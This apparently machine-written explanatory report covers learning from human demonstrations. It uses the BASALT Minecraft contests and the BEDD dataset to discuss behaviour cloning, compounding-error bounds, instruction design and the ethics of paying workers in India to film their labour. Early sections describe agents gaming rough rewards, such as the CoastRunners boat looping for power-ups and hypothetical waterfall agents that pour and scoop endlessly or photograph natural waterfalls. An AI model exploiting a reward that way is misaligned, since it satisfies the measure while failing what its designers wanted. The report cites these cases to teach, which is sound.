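# Human demonstration data for tasks that are hard to specify with rewards: collecting, checking and documenting it

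## Why some tasks are taught by demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of someone doing it. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person in it is called the demonstrator. Training turns the demonstrations into a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes at a given moment to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The program or robot that acts on the policy is called the agent.

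Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, trains a policy from rewards instead of demonstrations. The agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that earns a higher total reward. This works very well where the reward is easy to write, as in the board game Go, where a program can check who won. It works badly where designers know what they want but cannot express it as a formula.

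A task is fuzzy if people can tell whether it was done well but cannot easily write a reward function for it. Fuzziness comes in degrees, because with enough effort somebody might produce a passable formula for almost any task.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a rough reward is risky because training treats the reward function as the definitive statement of good behaviour in every situation, when it is only one piece of evidence about what the designer wanted. They give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score learned to loop forever collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

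### Four tasks in Minecraft

Shah and his co-organisers proposed BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) as a contest for the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It opened in July 2021, according to *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. BASALT used human demonstrations to replace the reward, whereas an older related contest, MineRL Diamond, used them to speed up learning on tasks with a fixed reward, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. Competitors received a short English description of each task and no reward function, and people judged the resulting agents by watching videos. A second contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, followed in 2022.

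The setting is Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a landscape of blocks that they can dig up and place. The organisers wanted a world whose design does not reveal the goal. Minecraft players pursue many kinds of projects, and the game does not mark any of them as the right one. In many Atari games, by contrast, an agent that fails to play as intended soon dies, so even agents driven by curiosity alone, with no reward, tend to score well.

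In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and must find a natural cave. In MakeWaterfall, it starts among steep hills with two buckets of water and must make a waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers had the agent throw a snowball to end the attempt and counted its view at that moment as the picture. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent must build a pen beside a village house, with two farm animals of the same kind inside. In BuildVillageHouse, it must add a house in the village's style without damaging the village.

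One attempt at a task, from its start to its end, is an episode. The sequence of observations and actions within it is the trajectory, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, write as

$$\tau = [s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_N, a_N].$$

Here each $a$ is a set of key presses and mouse movements, and each $s$ is the picture on the player's screen. The game produces twenty such pairs a second. By convention $s$ stands for "state", but the picture leaves out parts of the world's state, such as a wall behind the player.

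The rest of this report uses BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, as its worked example. A team from Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research, OpenAI and several other institutions built it for the 2022 contest and then released it as a standing benchmark. It has two main parts. The Demonstrations Dataset holds 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, totalling 361 hours and about 26 million image-action pairs. OpenAI paid for these demonstrations. The Evaluation Dataset holds 3,049 judgements in which a person watched two attempts at the same task and chose the better one.

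### Trying to write a reward for the waterfall

The 2021 BASALT rules let competitors try to write a reward for MakeWaterfall, but they had to compute it from what the agent itself receives, which in this task means pixels and the contents of its inventory. The rules did not allow them to read the map out of the simulator because, as an organiser put it in the forum discussion of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can extract the state of physical reality either.

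A simple reward might give one point whenever a full water bucket in the inventory becomes an empty one. An agent can earn that point by tipping water onto flat ground. Players can also scoop water back up, and two buckets are enough for an endless supply. The highest-scoring behaviour is therefore to pour and scoop until time runs out, which is the same problem as with the CoastRunners boat.

The reward could instead come only at the end, and only if an image classifier finds falling water in the final picture. But the hills may contain natural waterfalls, and a picture of one would get the full reward. So would a picture taken with the camera right up against the water.

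Suppose, then, that the reward requires the agent to have emptied a bucket and falling water to fill between a tenth and a half of the last frame. That rules out the loop and the close-up, but the agent can still empty its bucket into a ditch and photograph a natural waterfall elsewhere. If the designer prevents this by tracking where the agent poured, a trickle down a dirt bank still scores as well as a cascade off a cliff above a lake, because the formula doesn't measure how scenic the picture is. The designer can add terms for height, sky and distance to the horizon, but an agent can satisfy each of them without making a good picture. Eventually the designer asks people to rate pictures and fits a model to the ratings. This is sensible, but the reward is then learned from human judgement rather than written by hand.

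Milani and colleagues report that GoUp, one of the two top programs in the 2022 contest, made waterfalls at a rate close to that of human players but did poorly on every other criterion, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A reward that checked only for a waterfall would not have penalized these failures.

One participant in the forum discussion doubted that MakeWaterfall was fuzzy enough, suggesting that someone could solve it without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The organiser granted that this was possible, and added that the team had tried to think of hand-crafted solutions and had dropped a couple of tasks that looked vulnerable to them. The 2021 competition partly supported the commenter, because the winning team, KAIROS, did far better than anyone else on MakeWaterfall with a hand-designed sequence of subtasks. But KAIROS still used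 a policy learned from human demonstrations to find its way to a good spot for the waterfall, the one part of the task that calls for taste.

### Behaviour cloning

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It treats every recorded moment as a separate training example, with the picture as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, and trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual objective. In the notation used here, with $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, it is

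$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies the chosen model can represent, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy gives to action $a$ when the screen shows $s$. A step adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives probability 1 to the key the demonstrator pressed, about 0.7 if it gives that key 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Language models learn to predict the next word by minimizing the same loss.

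The formula is attractive because it contains no reward, but it also does not account for which steps matter. An average waterfall episode in BEDD lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps, and emptying the bucket takes up very few of them. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the official page of the 2021 contest, reports that the organisers' own cloned agent wandered the hills and did not make waterfalls, because the demonstrators mostly walked. Newer systems have the same problem. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, notes that the standard loss gives a filler word in the model's reasoning the same weight as a word of the action it carries out.

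The cloned agent also had no memory and acted only on the current image, so it could not distinguish a waterfall it had made from one it had found. A rival team, obsidian, used a different imitation method and a network with memory, and its agent learned to stay nearby and end the episode after placing the water.

### Why small errors compound

The cloning loss measures a policy in situations the demonstrator reached. Once the policy is in control, its actions determine which situations come next. A slightly wrong turn leads to a view that isn't in any recording, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

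Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps. Suppose also that the policy $\pi$ differs from the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the demonstrator gets into. The chance of at least one departure during the episode is then at most $T\varepsilon$. After a departure, the worst case is that every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

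$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the task length $T$, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow this fast on some problems. They also show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator could recover from any mistake within a few steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. Lowering that rate requires corrective demonstrations, recorded where the policy goes wrong.

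Some arithmetic shows how demanding long episodes are. Suppose that a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of every other step. The chance of an episode with no error at all is $0.999^T$. With the average lengths of human episodes in BEDD, this comes to:

| Task | Average length | Steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 60 s | 1,200 | 30% |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 s | 1,680 | 19% |
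| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 119 s | 2,380 | 9% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 391 s | 7,820 | 0.04% |

To build nine houses out of ten without an error, the policy could afford about one error in 74,000 steps.

These figures come from a simple model, and real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. Most wrong key presses do no harm. An agent that drifts slightly left on an open plain can still find a cave, but one that walks into a ravine may fail. Errors also cluster, since one makes the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks. The quadratic bound doesn't help with the numbers in the table either. For FindCave, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,440, but the total loss over an episode of 1,200 steps cannot exceed 1,200. The bound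 is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$.

For over a decade many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that plain cloning is fundamentally worse than methods that keep going back to the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues showed that this was too quick. Earlier analyses bounded the average error per step and then scaled it up by the length of the episode. Theirs bounds the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the episode. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy falls short of the demonstrator's total reward by at most

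$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that an episode can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. $T$ does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. If the whole episode earns at most 1, length drops out altogether. (This assumes that one network acts at every step, as in nearly all practice, so that $|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$.)

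The newer result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds for any given $\varepsilon$, because it concerns how small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The table above keeps the error rate at 0.001 whether the episode lasts one minute or six and a half. Under Foster's assumptions, the rate would change with the episode's length, because a given number of demonstrations sets the same upper limit on the chance of any departure in the whole episode, however long it is. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory, though the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people.

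People fit these assumptions less well. Two players in the same village build different houses, and one player may build differently on different days. For demonstrators who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length if every step earns reward. Players also remember things, such as which waterfall is theirs. A policy without memory cannot represent such a player, so if $\Pi$ contains only memoryless policies, it does not contain the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this kind of mismatch in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They find that errors then amplify with length, and that no next-step-prediction objective avoids this.

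Robots pose an additional difficulty because a joint can move by any amount, whereas a key is either up or down. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs cases in which the error of a simple imitating policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system is stable and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this, as can data that spread widely enough. Rounding movements to a fixed set of values is also common. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the length of the task, provided that the system is stable and the policy suitably smooth.

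The robot-learning experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carries out before it observes its surroundings again. Compounding error played a significant role in the results with 100 demonstrations, the smallest dataset, and a modest role with larger ones. The square of the episode length is therefore a poor rule for planning data collection. The theory's guarantees are weakest for long tasks in which demonstrators vary and rely on memory, and BuildVillageHouse has all of these features.

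### What a demonstration leaves open

A reward measures how good a result is, but the agent must work out how to achieve it. A demonstration of the waterfall task shows how, including the route up the hill, the choice of ledge, the walk back to get a better view, and when to stop. Demonstrations also capture restraint that nobody thought to specify, such as walking around a villager's crops on the way to a building site, and they prove that the task is possible with the tools provided.

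A recording of a demonstration shows what the player did, but not why. Suppose a player climbs the highest hill nearby, pours water over the edge, backs away and takes a picture of the waterfall. The player may have wanted the tallest possible waterfall, the nearest ledge, or the ledge with the best view behind it. All three intentions produce the same recording, but they could lead to different choices on another map, where the highest ledge overlooks bare rock and a lower one overlooks a lake. The recording does not show which ledge to choose there. Demonstrations on more varied maps would rule out some candidate reward functions, but never all of them, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and is therefore consistent with any recording. *Mavrl* (2026), a paper on combining several kinds of human feedback, makes the general point that demonstrations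 constrain the reward only along the path the expert took.

In 67 of BEDD's FindCave episodes, the player finds a cave, explores it without ending the episode, then leaves to look for other caves. The video alone doesn't show whether the player meant to explore caves, meant to count them, or forgot to stop. BEDD could treat this as a fault because its makers had the written instructions.

Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions without having to infer their goal. This is harmless while the policy encounters situations like the recorded ones. In unfamiliar situations, however, what the demonstrator would have done depends on that goal, and compounding errors lead the policy into such situations.

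To give a preference judgement, a person watches two attempts and says which is better, and does not need to be able to perform the task. The attempts can be the policy's own, mistakes included, so the judgements can cover situations that no demonstrator would enter. But a single verdict on two episodes of several thousand steps gives very little information about which steps were at fault, and it is useless when both agents are spinning in circles. AIcrowd therefore recommended starting with demonstrations and then using comparisons for general improvement.

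One team in the 2021 contest, NotYourRL, tried the combination. Because it was short of time, the team generated its preferences by rule, always ranking human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but carried little information about the task, and they expect that comparisons by real people would have helped more.

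## Writing the instructions and recruiting the demonstrators

A recording does not show what the demonstrator was trying to do, so the written instructions are the best evidence of it. BEDD includes the exact text sent to its contractors, along with the job advertisement and the rate of pay.

### What the contractors read

For each task, the contractors received a paragraph or two of text, a time limit and a link to an example video. They marked all four tasks as finished with the same end signal, which was to open the game's menu and press "Save and Quit to Title".

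| Task | Goal | Restrictions | Time limit | Left to taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Look around for a cave and quit once inside | No digging down from the surface | 3 min | Where to look |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a waterfall, then move to where it makes a good picture | None | 5 min | What is beautiful, what is scenic |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Pen at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate | No mixing of animals, no harm to the village | 5 min | Which house, what shape of pen |
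| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style, then turn slowly to show it | No harm to the village, under ten minutes of building | 12 min | What the style is, where a house belongs |

The team did not try to define "beautiful", "scenic" or "appropriate". In the house task, it told contractors not to copy an existing house exactly, because it wanted slight deviations within the same style. This variety makes cloning harder, but a policy trained on hundreds of copies of one house would learn to build that house and learn very little about style.

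The restrictions are much more detailed. A contractor told only to avoid harming the village would have to guess what counts as harm, so the text gives examples: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. It also permits some things a careful person might avoid, such as reshaping the ground beside a house or killing surplus animals that wander into the pen. Without these permissions, some contractors would have levelled the site while others searched for flat ground, and someone reading the data might have mistaken this for a difference in taste.

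A cloned policy is trained only on the demonstrations, not on the restrictions the demonstrators were given. Hardly anyone digs down from the surface in the thousands of FindCave episodes, so the policy learns to give digging a low probability. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether an action was forbidden or just didn't occur to anyone. If a developer later trains the policy further with a reward for being inside a cave, digging straight down is an obvious way to earn it, and the developer will have to write the rule again.

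The example videos clarify details that the text leaves open, such as how far into a cave a player must go before quitting. But if twenty people watch the same waterfall video, they may all build something like it, and the dataset would then contain less variety of taste than its size suggests.

Instructions can be much stricter than these. In the Indian town of Karur, employees of the data company Objectways fold hand towels with cameras on their foreheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* (2025) describes one day's script. The worker takes a towel from a basket on the right, using only the right hand, shakes it straight with both hands, folds it three times and puts it in the left corner of the desk. Anyone who misses a step or takes more than a minute starts again. Such a script makes faults easy to spot, and one employee said the team sometimes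 deletes 150 or 200 videos over small errors. But the script's author has already decided how to fold a towel, so the demonstrator supplies only the movements.

Micro1, a Californian company that buys recordings of housework, gives much looser instructions. It sends people filming instructions and a list of chores, and encourages them to film anything else they would like a robot to do, as Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. BEDD falls between the two. It fixes the goal, the restrictions and the ending, and leaves the middle of the task to the player. This division seems right for a fuzzy task, because the demonstrator's judgement shows in the middle.

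### How the photograph changed

The BEDD paper gives three descriptions of the picture that ends the waterfall task. In the main text, Milani and colleagues write that the agent can choose to end the episode, and that whatever it sees at that moment is its photograph. In the appendix, the agent takes the picture by throwing a snowball. In the contractors' instructions, which do not mention a snowball, the player is to find a good viewpoint and then quit through the menu.

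The first and third versions are consistent, since a human player ends the episode by quitting. The snowball is probably left over from the 2021 contest. Each version makes sense on its own, and someone who reads only one would think the matter settled. This causes problems when different people rely on different versions.

Suppose a researcher trains a policy on BEDD and tests it in an environment where throwing a snowball ends the episode. The contractors had no instruction to throw one, so the policy is unlikely to do so. It may build a fine waterfall, walk to a good viewpoint and then stand there until time runs out. The agent would seem unable to take photographs, even though it had copied its demonstrators faithfully.

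Minecraft players press Escape to open the menu, but also to close their inventory. If the test environment ends the episode at any press of that key, a policy that copies a contractor by checking its tools and then closing the inventory with Escape will end the episode before it pours any water. The menu also covers part of the screen, so the last frame of a recording may show buttons in front of the waterfall. A program that extracts the photograph should use the frame before the key press.

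Even with a consistent end signal, a policy can easily learn the wrong timing. An average waterfall episode has 1,680 steps and ends once. A policy that learned only how often people quit, and nothing about when, would quit with probability 1/1680 at each step. The chance that it quits before an average demonstrator would have finished is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1680}\right)^{1680} \approx 0.63,$$

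and half of its episodes would be over within 58 seconds. To do better it must connect quitting with something on the screen. A waterfall in view is the obvious candidate, though for a policy without memory a natural one would do as well.

Preparing the data can remove another clue. The training example that Milani and colleagues supply with BEDD drops every step in which the player does nothing. A player who stops to consider the view before quitting produces such steps, so the policy is trained on the walk to the viewpoint and the key press to quit, but not on the pause between them.

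The other tasks have smaller discrepancies. In the animal pen task, contractors could use rabbits, which the appendix's task description omits, and they needed at least two animals, where the description specifies a pair. The largest of these discrepancies is in the house task. Contractors had to finish with a tour, turning slowly to show the walls and roof, which the agent's task description doesn't include. A policy that clones this behaviour will build something and then turn on the spot, which a judge who knows only the task description could mistake for a malfunction.

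The remedy is to draw the contractors' brief, the agent's task description and the judges' form from one text, and to label each recording with the version of that text the demonstrator had read. Then a change from snowball to menu appears in the data as a change of version, and a user can handle the two groups of recordings separately.

### Twenty contractors at twenty dollars an hour

OpenAI funded 20 contractors, who earned $20 an hour and made the recordings between April and July 2022. Three members of the BASALT team added some of their own. The contractors came through Upwork, a freelancing website. The advertisement offered pay for playing Minecraft and called for native English fluency and a microphone, because the original job was to record narrated play for other datasets. It did not require experience with the game, but people without it did not continue. By the time BEDD began,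 the contractors had experience using the recorder and following written English instructions.

At $20 an hour, the 361 recorded hours come to about $7,200, or an average of 55 cents for each of the 13,128 episodes. The average varies by task, from 33 cents for a cave and 46 cents for a waterfall to 66 cents for an animal pen and $2.19 for a house.

This estimate covers only the labour in the recordings, so the real cost was higher. It omits Upwork's fees, building the modified game that made the recordings, storing 651 gigabytes of data, the team's hours writing instructions and inspecting files, and whatever the contractors did between episodes. The earlier projects had already paid for the contractors' training, which a new project would have to pay for itself. On the other hand, the 361 hours include the team members' own play, which may have cost nothing extra. The team set aside $10,000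 for the contractors, which is probably a safer planning figure than $7,200.

Rejected recordings also affect the price. Objectways' founder told Yang that only about half of the footage its contractors submit is usable. If a company pays for all the footage, each usable hour costs about twice the hourly rate. If it pays only for what it accepts, the contractors go unpaid for the rest.

An advantage of hourly pay for fuzzy tasks is that it doesn't reward rushing. A contractor paid per house has a reason to put up four walls and move on without looking at the village first. Hourly pay can tempt contractors to work slowly, but the time limits keep that in check.

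### Who should demonstrate

With only twenty contractors, one person's misunderstanding can visibly affect the data. The file names of the 67 FindCave episodes in which the player kept exploring all begin with the same alias, "shabby-pink-molly". If each alias belongs to one contractor, as it probably does, one person misread the end signal 67 times. That is about a quarter of the 270 or so episodes each contractor would have recorded if FindCave had been divided equally. A reviewer who watched each contractor's first five recordings could have corrected the mistake that day.

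A single demonstrator gives the most consistent data, which suits behaviour cloning. But a policy trained on one person also learns that person's habits and cannot separate them from the task. Buyers of household recordings tend to want many people. In The Free Press' *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company*, a co-founder of MicroAGI, a German company that films cleaners and cooks, says diversity is all the company cares about, down to the size of the hands. Such variety is reasonable for a robot that must work in any kitchen. For building a house in the style of a village, a few skilled builders working on many different maps would probably be more useful than hundreds of beginners.

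Demonstrators' skill matters most when nobody can write complete instructions for the task. Most of the Objectways employees who fold towels are engineers with little practice at it, which may help to explain the deleted videos. Sneha Jegadish, who records housework at home for the same company, had to learn some of the chores from her mother first, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Ashish Narayan, a machine technician at a textile factory in Nagpur, is by contrast skilled at the work he records. The Indian Express' *I'm working in my own grave* describes how the camera on his forehead records him easing his grip as he frees a jammed machine, so that the thread running through it does not break. An engineer following a list of hand movements could not demonstrate this, because whoever wrote the list would not know to include it.

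These anecdotes do not measure how much better a policy becomes when experts train it. They do suggest that lay workers are adequate for tasks most adults can do well, such as wiping a table, and that a project needs experts when the value of a demonstration lies in judgement that takes years to acquire. BEDD's contractors fell between these two groups, since they knew Minecraft well but nobody tested whether they could build an attractive house.

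Demonstrations for language models are usually written answers to a question or request, so a demonstrator can paste in a chatbot's answer instead of writing one. That answer may be fluent and correct, so a reviewer who checks only quality will pass it. The buyer has then paid for human judgement but received another model's output, including its typical phrasing and mistakes. A writing test before hiring shows that applicants can do the work, but not that they will keep doing it themselves once hired. A recording of the writing process, including drafts and pauses, is better evidence of who wrote the text than the finished text alone, but it also puts demonstrators under closer surveillance.

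### The market for head-camera recordings

Robot developers in 2026 buy far more demonstration data than BEDD contains. Most of it is egocentric data, meaning video from a camera on the demonstrator's head. According to Yang, Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who record more than 160,000 hours a month. At that rate, the company receives as much footage as all of BEDD in under two hours. The investment firm Stellaris Venture Partners estimates that robotics laboratories will need between 100 million and one billion hours over the next two or three years.

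Head cameras are popular because they are cheap. Filming a person takes only a phone and a strap, while teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while its sensors and commands are recorded, needs a robot for every demonstrator. There is also some evidence that the footage helps robots learn. Yang cites a February 2026 report that success rates on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe rose by more than 50% after the chip designer Nvidia added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to robot training.

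Demand was still growing late in the year. In November 2026 Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, launched a platform on which gig workers film themselves, and it says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

Pay depends heavily on where the demonstrator lives. In Los Angeles, the staffing company Instawork offered $80 for two hours of chores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). MicroAGI's cleaners in Brooklyn make around $30 an hour. Micro1 pays a Nigerian medical student $15 an hour, which is a good rate in a country with high unemployment, according to The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*, a Russian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

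Indian rates are much lower. AFP's *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in Chennai who earns 250 rupees (about $2.60) an hour slicing mangoes for Objectways. An app sounds an alarm when her hands leave the picture. Rashdan Technologies pays $5 to $10 for eight to ten hours of recorded work, roughly a dollar an hour or less, according to Realtid's *De bär kameror på huvudet för att träna AI*, a Swedish summary of a BBC report. People such as barbers earn this on top of their usual income.

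### What the workers know

Two women on the same factory floor in Karur packed aprons with cameras on their heads. Kannagi Periyasaamy knew that she was teaching robots to fold, check and package, and earned about $2.60 an hour extra for it. Shoba Kirubakaran was wearing a camera for the third time, but nobody at the company had explained its purpose to her, and she learned it from NPR's reporters. She earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or about 40 cents an hour, so Periyasaamy's extra pay for recording was more than six times Kirubakaran's ordinary hourly wage.

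In other factories, managers gave a false or incomplete reason. Narayan's manager told him that the exercise would "improve operations". The best-documented case involves Egolab, a startup that two Indian teenagers founded in January 2026 and the American company Build AI bought in March. That spring, Egolab's cameras appeared in two factories near Delhi owned by Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel, which are unconnected companies.

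In *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, by the news site Scroll, workers at Pearl Global said visiting executives had described the cameras as a way to find out what workers did during their shifts. They also said nobody had obtained their consent, spoken or written. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, which draws on interviews with 20 workers at the two factories, reports several other explanations. Personnel staff told tailors that clients would admire the footage and place more orders, leading to pay rises. A personnel manager at Pearl Apparel admitted that senior management had never explained the purpose to them either, so they had told workers the videos would train future staff.

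Some of the tailors prised open the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that included everything they had said.

Egolab's documents instead describe volunteers who opt in and can withdraw at any time, and footage with blurred faces and muted voices. The company's head of business operations, Arnav Kabra, told Scroll that it had taken consent "in our own way", and did not elaborate. Both accounts of muting may be true, since the company could remove voices after collection, but the original recordings, which the tailors heard, would still contain them. The accounts of consent do conflict, and the workers' is more convincing because reporters from two outlets heard it separately and managers at Pearl Apparel confirmed that they had no explanation to pass on.

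Egolab also offered the factory owners reports on their workers' productivity in return for access. According to a sample report, workers were idle for an average of 2.2 hours a day. The report also identified a group who had gathered near one camera wearer in the afternoon. So the explanation about monitoring was partly accurate, because the same cameras that recorded demonstrations for robots also let the employer watch the workers.

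This is bad for both the workers and the data. People who believe that a manager is timing them have a reason to look busy, and those who resent the camera take it off. A manager told The Wire that no worker at Pearl Apparel wore it for the full eight hours, and the trial ended at both factories after two weeks. Footage collected this way overrepresents the moments when people felt watched and were willing to put up with it. Demonstrators who know the purpose of the recording can help, for example by repeating a difficult movement or reporting a recording that went wrong.

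Demonstrators who know how their footage will be used may still lack written terms. In Bengaluru's New Thippasandra market, Instawork's representatives told shopkeepers that their footage would train robots, and several vendors also heard that the robots might eventually do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor, said that this did not feel okay but that she was being paid. The News Minute's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* found that she and the others had no written contract to point to when their pay, which began at 300 rupees an hour, fell to 200 for most of them within days, without warning. Instawork was meanwhile advertising for staff to record scripted kitchen tasks in the same city, at a fixed 25,000 rupees a month with training and a supervisor.

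Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, argues that agreement under such conditions may not be valid. He cites a 1982 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised that poverty can make labour forced. This is a strong claim to make about a voluntary side job that a vendor can refuse, and it would also invalidate consent to much other casual work. It is more persuasive in a factory, where workers would have to defy a supervisor to refuse a camera. IBTimes UK's *This Is a Dystopian Nightmare*, which summarises a Guardian investigation of six factories in five Indian states, reports that the factories were paid for allowing the recordings and the workers got nothing extra.

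BEDD's advertisement was clearer than most of these briefings about what would be collected, but less clear about how it would be used. It told applicants that the modified game would collect and upload their play and their voice, and nothing on their computer unrelated to Minecraft. It did not mention training an AI or publicly releasing the recordings, which anyone can now download for free. The contractors may have learned this later. The team did not ask for narration and says it will not release any that the recorder picked up.

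### Training a replacement

Narayan compares wearing the camera to working in his own grave while making his own casket. India's oldest trade union says using workers to build automation tools adds to the exploitation they already face, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). Periyasaamy also expects a robot to take her job, and plans to keep cattle when it does, but she told NPR she was proud to be able to teach it well.

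The companies answer that the robots will do different work, or do the same work elsewhere. Objectways' chief executive says that his Indian clients want machines for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote places, and that robots will cost more than human labour in India. The cost argument applies only to robots in India, and robot prices may fall. According to Yang, 90% of the company's customers are in the United States, where labour costs far more. A robot that packs aprons there could reduce orders from Karur even if no one in Karur installs one.

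No report has shown that robots trained on these recordings have taken the jobs of the people in them. In April 2026 an official of the International Federation of Robotics put robots' success rate at folding T-shirts at around 70 or 80%, too low for industry. The job losses that workers fear are therefore still a prediction, but they already receive income from the recordings. Mohammed Arman, a garment worker quoted by the BBC, called this income important for supporting his family. Rashdan, the company that collects such recordings in Bengaluru, says it prioritises consent and withholds identifying details from its customers.

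Individual consent does not address the effect on everyone else in the trade. If a thousand tailors agree to be recorded, refusing does not protect another tailor, and those who agree are selling a skill that the others also live by. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research group in Bengaluru, concludes in Scroll that workers need collective rights over such data. A union could then negotiate over pay, later uses and perhaps a share of the proceeds. Collective rights fit the problem better than a longer consent form would, but they depend on an organisation that can bargain, which few street vendors or home recorders have.

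### People who happen to be in the picture

A head camera records whatever the wearer looks at. In a shop that includes the customers, and in a home it can include a child, letters on a table or an open laptop. Apart from its microphone, BEDD's recorder captured only a game, so it avoided this problem.

Blurring is the usual way to protect the privacy of people who appear in the footage. MicroAGI's service cleans homes for free in return for footage, and one of its cleaners told a writer for The Free Press that the software would blur the writer's face. Blurring faces does not hide the layout of the apartment or disguise voices. The person who books the cleaner can agree to be recorded, but can hardly agree on behalf of a flatmate or a guest.

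The Indian service Pronto records domestic workers in customers' homes with cameras the workers wear. Human Rights Research points out that Pronto's privacy rules all concern the customer, and that its consent arrangements largely leave out the worker. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology is examining the practice.

Recording office work raises the same problem. To train an agent that handles invoices or answers customers, a developer needs recordings of people doing that work, including their clicks and key presses. A full screen recording also captures private messages, passwords as people type them, and the records of clients who don't know about the recording. The cautious approach is to follow BEDD and record only one application, filled with invented accounts. This loses some realism, but a demonstrator can process an imaginary invoice about as well as a real one.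 If the task depends on real cases, the employer should at least let people pause the recorder and delete a session before anyone else sees it.

### The law on recordings at work

Egolab claimed to comply with India's main data protection statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. This meant very little at the time, because the sections that govern the processing of personal data take effect only on 13 May 2027 (Mondaq, *Can Employers Monitor Employee Devices, Emails And Communications Under India's DPDP Act?*).

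Even then, employers will not always need consent, because Section 7(i) allows them to process personal data for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss or liability. Mondaq cautions that monitoring for an unrelated purpose may need a separate legal basis. Selling footage to a robotics company and reusing an office's security logs to train an agent both look like unrelated purposes. But a factory that also receives productivity reports could argue that the recording itself serves employment purposes, leaving only the resale in dispute.

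It is also unclear whether the Act covers such footage. Kapoor thinks that video of hands at work falls outside the usual notion of personal data, because it hardly matters whose hands they are. That may be right for an edited clip of two hands and a sleeve, but it is doubtful for Egolab's original recordings, which contained voices. The people who handed out the cameras also wrote down each device's serial number beside the worker's factory ID.

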